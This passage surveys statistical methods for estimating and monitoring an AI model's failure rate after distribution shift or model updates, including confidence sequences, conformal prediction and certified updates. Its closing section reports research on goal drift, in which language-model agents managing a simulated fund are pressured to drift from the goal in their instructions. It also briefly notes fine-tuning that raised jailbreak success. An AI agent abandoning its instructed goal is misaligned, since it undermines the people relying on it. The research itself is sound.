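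Their curve is discouraging for systems that rarely fail. If deployment inputs vary in directions that never varied in training, the model can't have learned how those directions affect the correct answer. Suppose these directions add 1% to the variance of the true score, the weighted sum whose sign gives the correct answer. By their formula, a classifier that never failed on the old distribution will fail on about 3.2% of new cases.

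### When higher accuracy before a shift means lower accuracy after it

The line does not hold for every dataset or every model. On tissue images, Miller and colleagues found that classifiers with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals ranged from 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. On wildlife camera photographs, networks pretrained on a large general set of images followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

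Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where the line slopes downwards. They took ten networks trained on the tissue images and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that were slightly more accurate at the old hospitals were less accurate at the new one. They also found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets. Earlier researchers could have missed these patterns because of how they chose models. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ten-pass versions of all ten networks on one chart, the downward slope disappeared.

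Models that are more accurate before the shift can be less accurate after it if they rely on a clue that becomes misleading. If cows usually stand on grass in the training photographs and on sand in deployment, while camels do the opposite, a classifier that relies more on the background will do better on the old photographs and worse on the new ones.

A close fit to noisy training data can have the same effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of object was correlated with the region, and randomly corrupted labels with a probability of one half. Among the networks that reproduced every corrupted training label, those with higher accuracy on the old distribution tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker for networks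 that trained on the noisy labels without fitting them perfectly.

Sanyal and colleagues argue that a model memorises wrong labels by putting weight on many irrelevant features. Each weight does little harm on the old distribution, but a shift that moves many of these features against the weights can outweigh the real signal. In their linear simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy on the old distribution and lowered it on the new one. They added the noise and the misleading correlation themselves, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use. Their result is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a better in-sample fit always helps at least a little.

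### Finding the line without correct answers

Even where the line exists, fitting it normally requires labelled cases from deployment. Baek and colleagues avoid this by using agreement between models. Two models agree on a case if they give it the same label, which developers can check without knowing the correct label. The method measures agreement rates for many pairs of networks on old and new inputs, and fits a line to those rates on the probit scale. It then uses that line to estimate each model's accuracy on new inputs from its accuracy on old ones.

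In tests, whenever accuracy closely followed a line, agreement between networks followed one with nearly the same slope and intercept. On the tissue and wildlife images, neither closely followed a line. Developers can therefore check whether agreement follows a line before they trust the estimate. The best version of the method had an average error of about 2 points or less on seven of the eight shifts with a clear line. On the tissue and wildlife images, its average error was about 5 points, compared with about 12 for ATC. The method needs several networks, but successive saved versions from a single training run worked almost as well.

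Baek and colleagues can't explain why the two lines match, and the lines often don't match for other kinds of model. The estimate also assumes that the lines still match under drift, but the correct answers can change without affecting how often the models agree.

When failures are rare, a small mismatch between the lines can cause a large relative error in the estimated failure rate. On one set of remade photographs, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287, while the agreement line had a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. If the lines hold at failure rates as low as 0.2%, a model with that rate before the shift has a new failure rate of 2.7% according to the accuracy line, but only 1.4% according to the agreement line.

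### A bound from a hostile critic

Rosenfeld and Garg seek an upper bound on the failure rate instead of an estimate. A model fails when it disagrees with the correct answer, so its failure rate in deployment is its old failure rate plus the rise in that disagreement. Measuring the rise requires graded answers, so Rosenfeld and Garg look for a larger rise in disagreement that they can measure without grading.

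1. Run the model on inputs from training and from deployment, and record its internal features or its final scores for each label.
2. Train a *critic*, a linear classifier that uses those features or scores, to give the same labels as the model on training inputs and different labels on deployment inputs.
3. On fresh inputs, measure the share on which critic and model disagree, both in deployment ($d_Q$) and in training ($d_P$). The difference, $d_Q - d_P$, is the *disagreement discrepancy*.
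4. Add the discrepancy to the model's measured failure rate $\hat{p}$ on the training distribution, with an allowance for sampling error.

With $n_P$ labelled training cases and $n_Q$ unlabelled deployment inputs, the bound on the deployment failure rate $q$ is

$$q \le \hat{p} + d_Q - d_P + \sqrt{\frac{(n_P + 4n_Q)\ln(1/\eta)}{2\,n_P n_Q}},$$

where $\eta$ is the acceptable chance that sampling error makes the bound too low. Suppose a model fails on 5% of old cases, and its critic disagrees with it on 2% of training inputs and 20% of deployment inputs. The first three terms add up to 23%. With 10,000 cases from each distribution and $\eta$ at 1%, the allowance is 3.4 points, so the bound is about 26%.

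The bound is only "almost" provable because it requires the critic's discrepancy to be at least as large as that of the correct answers. This is plausible because the critic is trained to disagree with the model on deployment data, while the correct answers are not chosen to do so. But the critic is linear and its training only approximately maximizes the discrepancy, so a complicated pattern of correct answers could have a larger one. Rosenfeld and Garg had correct answers from deployment, so they could test the condition afterwards. They showed with high confidence that it was true on more than half of their datasets, and the test did not indicate that it was false on any of them.

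The condition is doubtful for *domain-adversarial* training, which trains a network to make its features look the same for training and deployment inputs. A critic that uses those features then has little information for telling the two apart, even if the model fails often. The method also assumes that each input has the same correct answer before and after the shift. For example, if the law changes but the questions don't, no critic can disagree with the model more often in deployment than in training, apart from sampling error. The bound then stays close to the old failure rate, however many answers have become wrong.

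Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image benchmarks, including satellite photographs, tissue slides, everyday objects and deliberately corrupted pictures. They set $\eta$ at 1%. The table shows how often each method's predicted failure rate was at least as high as the true one, and its average error in percentage points.

| Method | Not too low, ordinary training | Not too low, domain-adversarial training | Average error, ordinary training |
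|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 3% | 10.9 |
| ATC | 29% | 13% | 6.7 |
| Critic using internal features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 |
| Critic using final scores | 98.9% | 75% | 14.9 |
| Critic using final scores, no sampling allowance | 76% | 43% | 8.9 |

The critic that used final scores gave a valid bound about as often as $\eta$ requires, but its average error was more than twice ATC's. The critic that used internal features never gave a bound that was too low, but its average error was 28 points. Judging ATC as a bound is slightly unfair, since it isn't designed to err on the high side. Still, an estimate equally likely to be too high or too low would pass this test about half the time, and ATC passed it 29% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried making the older estimates more cautious, tuning the adjustment on all the datasets but one and testing it on the one left out.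 The adjusted estimates came fairly close to the target rate but didn't reach it, and their average errors were larger than the critic's.

For the assistant, the sampling allowance alone is 2.7 points at 95% confidence with 10,000 cases from each distribution, which is more than 13 times the measured failure rate. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 7.5 million cases from each distribution.

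### Why the estimates are most optimistic after large shifts

The older methods are most optimistic when true accuracy is low (see the opening section), and Baek and colleagues likewise found ATC inaccurate for models that did badly after a shift. This is probably largely because ordinary training does nothing to lower a network's confidence on inputs unlike its training data, so a large shift can produce many confident errors. ATC counts these errors as correct answers, so its estimate is accurate only if an equal number of correct answers score below its confidence threshold. When accuracy is low, there may be too few correct answers for this to happen. Suppose true accuracy is 20%, and half of the wrong answers, or 40% of all cases, score above the threshold. Even if every correct answer scores below it, ATC's estimate of accuracy is 40%.

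Estimates that treat agreement between two networks as a sign of accuracy have a similar weakness. Different networks often make the same mistakes, and without labels a shared mistake looks the same as a shared correct answer. The overestimation is also partly due to the fact that an accuracy estimate can't be below 0%, so if the true accuracy is close to zero, nearly every error is an overestimate.

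None of these methods applies directly to an assistant that writes free text. ATC needs a single confidence score for a whole answer, agreement needs a rule for deciding whether two differently worded answers are the same, and the critic needs a fixed list of labels. Developers could adapt these methods, but results on image classifiers are weak evidence that the adapted versions would work.

Grading a small random sample from deployment is a surprisingly strong alternative. If accuracy is 50%, an estimate from just 36 graded cases has an average error of about 6.7 points, which matches ATC's in the table, and the error is smaller at any other accuracy. Grading a sample also requires no assumption about the kind of shift. Methods without labels are most useful when correct answers are very slow or expensive to get, such as a diagnosis that takes months to confirm. But 36 cases would be far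 too few for the assistant, because even if its failure rate had risen fivefold to 1%, the sample would contain no failures about 70% of the time.

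## Monitoring and recalibrating from observed outcomes

Developers can track the assistant's failure rate directly by grading a random sample of its answers every day, without the assumptions that estimates from unlabelled data require. Suppose they grade 100 answers a day and will tolerate a failure rate of up to 1%. They want an alarm soon after the rate rises above 1%, and few false alarms.

### Why a daily test raises false alarms

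When nothing has changed, an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if the developers run it once, on a sample whose size they chose in advance. If they run a new test on each day's answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, after two weeks, and 99% after 90 days.

Pooling all the answers graded so far makes successive tests share most of their data, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it. With normally distributed data, a two-sided 5% test has a 14% chance of a false alarm over five equally spaced looks and a 37% chance over a hundred. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed the same effect in 1,000 simulated sequences of yes-or-no outcomes. They calculated an ordinary lower bound on the mean as each sequence grew. At any one sample size, the bound was too high about 10% of the time, as intended, but the share of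 sequences in which it had been too high at least once soon exceeded 10%.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the tests. For example, the test on day $i$ could use a false-alarm rate of 3.04% divided by $i^2$, since these rates add up to 5% over an unlimited number of days. The test on day 10 would then have a false-alarm rate of 0.03%. This controls false alarms but uses more data than necessary, because it doesn't account for how much the tests overlap.

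A *confidence sequence* is a series of confidence intervals that are all valid at once, however often the developers check them and whenever they stop. One way to build one is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on whether each graded answer will be a failure, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 1%. If the gambler bets only on failures and the true rate is 1% or less, no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the gambler's money *ever* reaches $20 to 1 in 20. The developers can check the total every day and raise an alarm when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the life of the system.

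A confidence sequence comes from playing a similar game against every possible failure rate, allowing bets in both directions, and keeping the rates against which the gambler has never reached $20. With at least 95% probability, the true rate is never excluded. However, each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval from the same data.

### A test for harmful changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to compare a model's risk before and after release. Their test has three ingredients: an upper bound $U$ on the old risk, a lower bound $L_t$ on the risk in deployment after $t$ graded cases, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It raises an alarm as soon as

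$$L_t > U + \varepsilon.$$

The old data are a fixed sample, so an ordinary bound is enough for $U$. The lower bound has to come from a confidence sequence because the developers recalculate it as grades arrive. If the risk has risen by no more than $\varepsilon$, a false alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds is wrong. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities.

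For the assistant, $U$ is 0.29% at 95% confidence, so a tolerance of 0.71 percentage points puts the alarm threshold at 1%. If the developers instead fixed the threshold at 1% in advance, they wouldn't need $U$ and could use the whole false-alarm allowance for $L_t$.

The test requires independent cases and a loss with a known maximum, but it allows any kind of shift. Grades can arrive late or in batches. If the deployment distribution keeps changing, a suitable $L_t$ bounds the *running risk*, the average risk since monitoring began.

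Hoeffding's inequality is again a poor choice when failures are rare. Podkopaev and Ramdas detected harmful shifts with fewer labels when they used bounds that adapt to the observed variance.

They also compared their test with *conformal test martingales*, an earlier method by Vovk and colleagues that accumulates evidence against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable. In simulations, this method behaved much the same under slow harmful and slow harmless drift, and consistently detected only sharp changes. It also missed a harmful shift that had happened before monitoring began, because the data after such a shift can be exchangeable with one another. Comparing the failure rate with its old value avoids this problem.

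### How many failures come before an alarm

Suppose the true failure rate is 2% from the start of monitoring. The most efficient test for distinguishing 2% from 1% adds up the logarithms of *likelihood ratios*, which compare how probable each graded result is at the two rates. A failure adds $\ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693$ to the total. A correct answer adds $\ln(0.98/0.99)$, which is about −0.0102. The average gain per label is

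$$0.02 \times 0.693 - 0.98 \times 0.0102 \approx 0.0039.$$

This is the gambler's game on a logarithmic scale, so a 5% false-alarm limit means waiting until the total reaches $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.0039 gives roughly 770 labels. (The real average is somewhat higher, because the last failure usually carries the total past 3.0.)

At 100 labels a day, the alarm comes after about 7.7 days on average. If the assistant handles a million cases a month, it fails on about 5,100 cases in that time, compared with about 2,600 at the tolerated rate. The graders see only about 15 of those failures. Because they see so few, the delay has a standard deviation of about 700 labels, nearly as large as its average.

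The table shows how the delay depends on the true rate. The last column assumes a test designed for that rate.

| True failure rate | Labels needed, test designed for 2% | Labels needed, test designed for the true rate | Failures before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7,500 | 2,700 | 14,000 |
| 2% | 770 | 770 | 5,100 |
| 5% | 120 | 70 | 1,200 |

A smaller rise leads to more failures before the alarm, because the delay grows faster than the failure rate falls. If the true rate is above the limit but below about 1.44%, the total in the test designed for 2% tends to fall, so that test may never raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid likelihood-ratio tests because these require known distributions for the losses, but for simple failures, developers only have to choose an alternative rate. A confidence sequence doesn't require that choice, but it usually needs more labels than a likelihood-ratio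 test designed for the right rate.

The calculation also assumes that the rate is already 2% when monitoring begins. If the assistant first spends 30 days at 0.2%, the total falls to about −26. After the rate rises to 2%, the total takes about 75 days to reach 3.0. The running risk has a similar problem, because the average since release takes 24 days at 2% to reach 1%.

The usual solution is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any test does. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Lorden that if each test has a false-alarm probability of at most $\delta$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$. With daily tests and a $\delta$ of 5%, the average is only guaranteed to be at least 20 days. Guaranteeing at least 1,000 days requires a $\delta$ of 0.1%, which raises the required total from 3.0 to 6.9. Detecting a rise to 2% then takes roughly 1,800 labels,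 or 18 days, during which the assistant fails about 12,000 times. It may be worth accepting more false alarms if investigating one is preferable to a few thousand failures.

The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the failure rate is acceptable, because the developers may have too few labels to detect a problem. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead requires evidence that the risk is acceptable. The system grades a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current risk that is valid at every check. The model runs normally only while this bound is below a set limit. Otherwise, the system withholds answers or hands cases to people, and may go on to restore an earlier version or retrain the model. The paper reports almost no periods of unsafe operation in tests on tissue images, pictures in several styles,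 and artificial data.

This rule is much more demanding for rare failures. By the rule of three, 100 labels without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. The assistant would need about 300 labels without a failure to meet a 1% limit at a single check, and more for a bound that holds at every check. A sample covering several days would provide enough labels but take longer to show a recent rise in failures.

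### Getting by with fewer labels

An automatic grader can assess far more answers than people can, but it makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of human grades to correct them. In the simplest version,

$$\text{estimate} = \text{automatic rate on ungraded cases} + (\text{human rate} - \text{automatic rate on human-graded cases}).$$

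Suppose an automatic grader marks 3% of 1,500 answers as failures. It also marks 4 of another 100 answers as failures, while people judge 3 of the same 100 to be failures. The estimated failure rate is 3% + (3% − 4%) = 2%. The grader's errors cancel on average, however poor it is, if both groups are random samples from the same traffic. Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and prove the same kind of limit on false alarms.

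The benefit depends on how well the two sets of grades agree. Zhang and colleagues multiply the automatic grades by a weight they estimate from past data. With the best weight and 15 automatically graded answers for every human-graded one, the variance of the estimate is $1 - \frac{15}{16}\rho^2$ times what it would be with human grades alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of grades. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the variance falls by 60%, so 100 human grades combined with the automatic ones are as informative as 250 human grades alone. If the automatic grader misses the assistant's rare failures, $\rho$ may be close to zero, and the automatic grades would then help little.

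The savings in their experiments were smaller. At each time step, the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only labels did so at about step 800. They also monitored a small language model that began to receive questions it couldn't answer. The risk passed the limit at step 280, the new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only test did so at about step 530. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the automatic grader, the alarm came at about step 450. By default they allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen these delays.

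In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues use no labels after release. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. They use labelled data from before release to choose a threshold such that most cases with predicted errors above it also have large actual errors. They then use a confidence sequence to monitor the share of new cases with predicted errors above the threshold, after subtracting the share that were false positives in the labelled data.

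This can work even if the second model is inaccurate, because it only has to rank most cases roughly correctly. On four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, the second model's R-squared was between 10% and 26%, but the method still detected 83% of the harmful shifts that the same test found with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. When the predicted errors were used directly in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, it detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues also tried their method on real changes, training income classifiers on data from one American state and testing them on other states and years. There it detected just 48% of the harmful shifts, though only about 2% of its alarms were false.

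Its guarantee against false alarms requires that false positives become no more common after release. Amoukou and colleagues checked afterwards and found that this held for only about half of the shifts. In the other half, the increase was often less than one percentage point. That is small for a model that often errs, but it is significant for the assistant, whose entire tolerated failure rate is one percent. Like the other estimates made without labels, the predicted errors miss any concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

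*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, which monitors disagreement between models, the quantity Rosenfeld and Garg used for a one-off bound. D3M gives the network's last layer a probability distribution over outputs instead of fixed outputs. It samples many alternative sets of predictions from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main model. The developers repeat this on many batches of held-out data to learn the usual range. After release, D3M raises an alarm if the rate for a new batch exceeds, for example, 90% of the held-out rates. It doesn't need the training data at that stage, which is useful for hospitals that can't keep or share patient records.

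In tests where accuracy was known to have fallen, D3M's detection rate on tissue images was 89% with batches of 10 inputs and 99% with batches of 50. On a remade set of photographs, the rates were 40% and 74%. On heart-disease data from different hospitals, the rate was 38% with 10 inputs, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and with 50 inputs the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this instability. They also tested D3M on a model that predicts deaths in hospital within 14 days. D3M raised few alarms over several years in which the model's performance barely changed, and it detected a real decline when the model, trained on adults aged 18 to 52, was applied to patients of other ages.

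D3M's formal guarantees apply to an idealised version with two possible labels and assume no concept drift. The false-alarm rate applies to a single batch. If a hospital checked a separate batch every month at a 10% rate, it would have about a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any shift. Continuous monitoring with D3M therefore requires a correction for repeated testing.

### Prediction sets that favour recent data

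An alarm doesn't change the model's outputs. *Conformal prediction* does, by replacing each single prediction with a set of possible outcomes that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a model that predicts house prices, it works as follows:

1. Measure the size of the model's error on each of 999 held-out sales.
2. Sort the errors and take the 900th smallest.
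3. For each new house, give the range of prices within that distance of the prediction.

If the new sale is exchangeable with the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, so the range has 90% *coverage*. This works for any model, though a bad model will have wide ranges. For a classifier, the output is a set of labels. A failure now means the correct outcome is outside the set, and the developers choose the failure rate in advance.

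Drift breaks the argument about ranks. Barber and colleagues give each old case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and use a weighted version of the sorted list. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states their guarantee as

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i), \qquad \tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_{j} w_j}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target failure rate, $Z$ is the sequence of old cases followed by the new one, and $Z^i$ is that sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ measures how much the swap changes the distribution of the sequence. If the data are exchangeable, the swap doesn't change the distribution, and full coverage remains whatever the weights. Otherwise, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, giving more weight to recent cases can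 reduce the loss of coverage.

Suppose the cases are independent and the distribution moves by at most 0.00001 in total variation distance from one case to the next. Swapping two cases then changes the distribution of the sequence by at most twice the distance between their distributions. With 10,000 old cases and equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 10 percentage points under the bound, from 90% to 80%. If each case instead has 0.999 times the weight of the next one, coverage falls by at most 2 points, but the estimate of the error range is noisier because the weights add up to only about 1,000 cases.

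The bound is much less useful after an abrupt change. If the new distribution has nothing in common with the old one, the bound guarantees nothing at first, since all the weight is on old data. After 3,000 new cases, old data have about 5% of the weight, and the bound guarantees at least 85% coverage. As with the earlier distance-based bounds, calculating the guarantee also requires assuming a limit on the drift.

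### Adjusting the target after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid any assumption about the drift by learning from each outcome. They let the failure rate used to construct the sets, $\alpha_t$, differ from the target $\alpha$, and update it after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

The error $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct outcome and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, which makes the next set slightly smaller, so it takes nine successes to cancel one miss.

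The guarantee follows from two facts. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes every possible outcome, so it can't miss and $\alpha_t$ must rise. If $\alpha_t$ exceeds 1, the set is empty, so it always misses and $\alpha_t$ must fall. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. The total change in $\alpha_t$ over $T$ cases is also $\gamma$ times the difference between the target number of misses, $\alpha T$, and the actual number. Since the total change is limited, so is the difference:

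$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha_1$ also 0.1 and 10,000 cases, the right-hand side is 0.905/50, or about 0.018. The share of misses must then be between about 8.2% and 11.8%, however the data change. After 1,000 cases, the bound is ten times looser, and the miss rate could be as high as 28%.

A larger step tightens the bound but makes the prediction sets vary more in size. If the step is very small, the method behaves almost like ordinary conformal prediction. Gibbs and Candès show that faster drift calls for a larger step, although the ideal size depends on quantities unknown in practice. The method also must receive the correct outcome after each prediction, which is realistic for share prices but less so for most of the assistant's answers.

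### What long-run coverage can hide

The guarantee covers only the average over a long period. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee for this reason. A method could meet a 90% coverage target exactly with useless predictions, by ignoring the inputs and repeating a cycle of nine sets that contain every possible outcome and one empty set.

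Gibbs and Candès's method can end up in nearly the same position. Suppose a model deteriorates so badly that its sets miss every time unless they include everything. $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1 and falls below zero after 23 consecutive misses. The method then cycles between one miss and nine sets that include everything. Its long-run coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but the sets no longer contain any information.

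Low failure rates make this worse. If the target is the assistant's measured rate of 0.2% and the step is still 0.005, a single miss would lower $\alpha_t$ from 0.002 to about −0.003. Each success raises it by only 0.00001, so the next 300 or so sets would include every possible answer. A smaller step would prevent this, but the method would respond much more slowly to a real shift.

In practice, coverage over shorter periods can be much better than the guarantee requires. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on daily volatility forecasts for 12 American shares, measuring coverage over moving periods of 500 trading days, about two years. With ordinary conformal prediction, which used a fixed target, coverage was far from 90% at times for some shares, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method did well on all 12. Gibbs and Candès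 show four shares in detail, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them. For those four, the adaptive method's coverage varied no more than it would have if each forecast had independently had a 10% chance of missing.

This is good evidence against failures that last for years, but 500 days is a long time in a financial crisis. A 90% target allows 50 misses in that period, and several could come in the same few weeks without making the average look unusual. Gibbs and Candès also prove that, for a simple kind of prediction algorithm, coverage is approximately right at most times if the shift is small. That result is closer to what users want, but it again requires a limit on drift.

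The update rule limits runs of misses. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, a run can last at most about 220 cases, or 23 if it starts with $\alpha_t$ near 0.1. The method ends these runs by giving larger prediction sets, and users can see the sets grow without knowing the correct outcomes. If a set includes every possible answer, users can tell that the model is no help for that case, whereas they may not notice that a single answer is wrong.

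Developers can therefore monitor the size of the sets as well as their coverage. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test works for both, since whether a set missed and whether it was too large to be useful are both yes-or-no outcomes. They used it to monitor the coverage of an image classifier's sets as they added fog to the pictures. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently raised an alarm. When they built larger sets by aiming for fewer misses, fog reduced coverage less, so monitoring coverage alone would have missed part of the harm.

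## When the model itself changes

When monitoring shows a rise in failures, developers usually want to change the model, but their test results are from the old version. Premise 3 of the opening argument, that the deployed model is the one the developers measured, becomes false if the developers retrain the model or if a provider replaces the model behind a service without telling its users. It can also become false while the model's *weights* (the numbers set during training) stay the same, because stored memories or a long record of earlier steps can change what the model does.

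Changes in a model are easier to detect than changes in the world, because anyone who can run both versions can give them the same inputs. Suppose the old assistant failed on 20 of 10,000 cases and an updated one fails on 30 of the same cases. If these were separate samples, chance would produce a rise this large about 8% of the time. But the developers can compare the versions case by case. If the update fixed 5 failures and broke 15 correct answers, then 15 of the 20 changes were for the worse, which would happen only about 2% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. Models that sample their outputs change some answers without any update, so the developers should also run the old version twice to see how many. An update that fixes 20 failures and creates 20 new ones leaves the failure rate at 0.2% but breaks 20 answers that someone may have relied on.

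### Silent updates by a provider

In the best-known measurement of a provider's updates, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. One task was to judge whether a number is prime. In a news report, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, Confino (2023) gave the result as a fall in accuracy from 98% to 2%.

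*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had almost always answered "prime" in March and almost always "composite" in June. They concluded that both versions were guessing. They also criticised the programming test, which checked only whether the output ran unedited. The June version lost marks for adding text around its code, whether or not the code was right.

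The study's revised version uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. If the March GPT-4 was right on 98% of the primes, its overall 84% means it was right on about 70% of the composites, which is better than guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor used harder composites, with no prime factor below 30. The June GPT-4 labeled about 99% of all the numbers composite, so it was better than the March version on composites and far worse on primes. A user's failure rate could have risen or fallen, depending on how many of their numbers were prime.

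Much of the change came from how GPT-4 responded to instructions. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Asking for steps raised accuracy by 24 points in March but made almost no difference in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, and they saw no evidence that capability had declined. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The distinction matters less for premise 3, because a failure rate is a property of outputs. Software that needs bare code breaks when it receives code with commentary, however capable the model is. OpenAI offered fixed, dated versions of its models, but at the time it kept each one for only a few months.

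### Certifying that an update has done no harm

Developers who retrain their own model know that it has changed, but they may not expect harmless data to make it less safe. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes experiments that trained two language models on different subsets of 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. The subsets were selected by the size of each example's *gradient*, which indicates how strongly the example pulls on the weights. After the Qwen model trained on the examples with the smallest gradients, attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 8.4% of the time, and the model scored 50.2 on a test of truthfulness. With moderate gradients, the figures were 10.2% and 42.5. The paper proposes that large gradients occur where safety training had moved the model away from its earlier behavior, so training on those examples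 can undo the change. The moderate-gradient version scored 0.8 points higher on ordinary tasks, so a developer who looked only at those tasks would have picked the less safe model.

The simplest safeguard is to run the new version on the old test cases. If the assistant again fails on 20 of 10,000, the 95% upper bound for that distribution is again 0.29%. But repeating a full evaluation after every update can be slow and expensive, and the old data may no longer be accessible. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, therefore certify a whole region of possible updates in advance:

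1. Draw a box around the current weights by setting a lower and an upper limit for each one.
2. For each held-out case from the old task, calculate limits on the model's outputs that hold for every setting of the weights in the box.
3. Count the case as a failure if those limits allow a wrong answer.
4. Adjust the box to make it as large as possible while the share of such failures stays below a chosen limit.
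5. After any later training, move each weight that has left the box back to its nearest edge.

The guarantee holds whatever the new data or training method, as long as the resulting network is in the box. It also avoids the enormous penalty that earlier bounds added for the number of possible networks, because step 3 already allows for the worst network in the box on each case. The developers still have to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 cases not used to choose the box, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so they could not use this version of the guarantee to certify a failure rate of 0.2% for the assistant, even if no case in step 3 counted as a failure.

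The larger obstacle is network size. The output limits in step 2 become looser with every layer, so the box may leave the early layers almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for small image networks, for a larger one in which later training changed only the last layer, and for a classifier of English reviews that was then trained on other languages. Useful guarantees would be much harder to obtain for an assistant that writes free text.

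Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, instead examine an update after it has happened. Their example is a model trained on scans from one hospital and updated with scans from another. They want to limit the change in its risk on the first hospital's patients. They do this by moving from the old risk to the new one in steps and adding up the largest change each step allows:

- from the old model's true risk to its measured risk on the old data;
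- from there to the new model's measured risk on the new data;
- from there to the new model's true risk on the new data;
- from there to its true risk on the old data.

The last step depends on how far the inputs have moved and how sensitive the new model is to its inputs. Nobody can calculate the highest possible sensitivity of a large network, so Anjidani and colleagues use a high percentile of the sensitivities they observe, such as the 99th, which makes the result closer to a diagnostic than a guarantee. The method also assumes covariate shift. With 10,000 cases, its allowance for noisy labels alone is about 3 points. In image tests, a simpler score based on the change in outputs and the shift in inputs ranked updates well by how much they changed the risk. Developers could use it to decide which updates need a full retest.

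### The same weights with a longer history

A language model can work as an *agent*, carrying out a task in many steps with a record of the earlier steps in its input, or *context*. Over a long task, the model may stop pursuing the goal in its instructions. Researchers call this *goal drift*.

If "the input" means only the latest request, the same request can get different responses at step 1 and step 200, so premise 3 is false. If it means the whole context, the model is unchanged and the inputs have shifted, so the problem is premise 2. Either way, a test of 10,000 separate short sessions provides little evidence about how the model behaves at step 200.

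*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which four models managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) set a goal of either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. News items and emails then pressured the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to change. A drift score of 0 meant the agent invested as it did without this pressure, and 1 meant the greatest possible drift.

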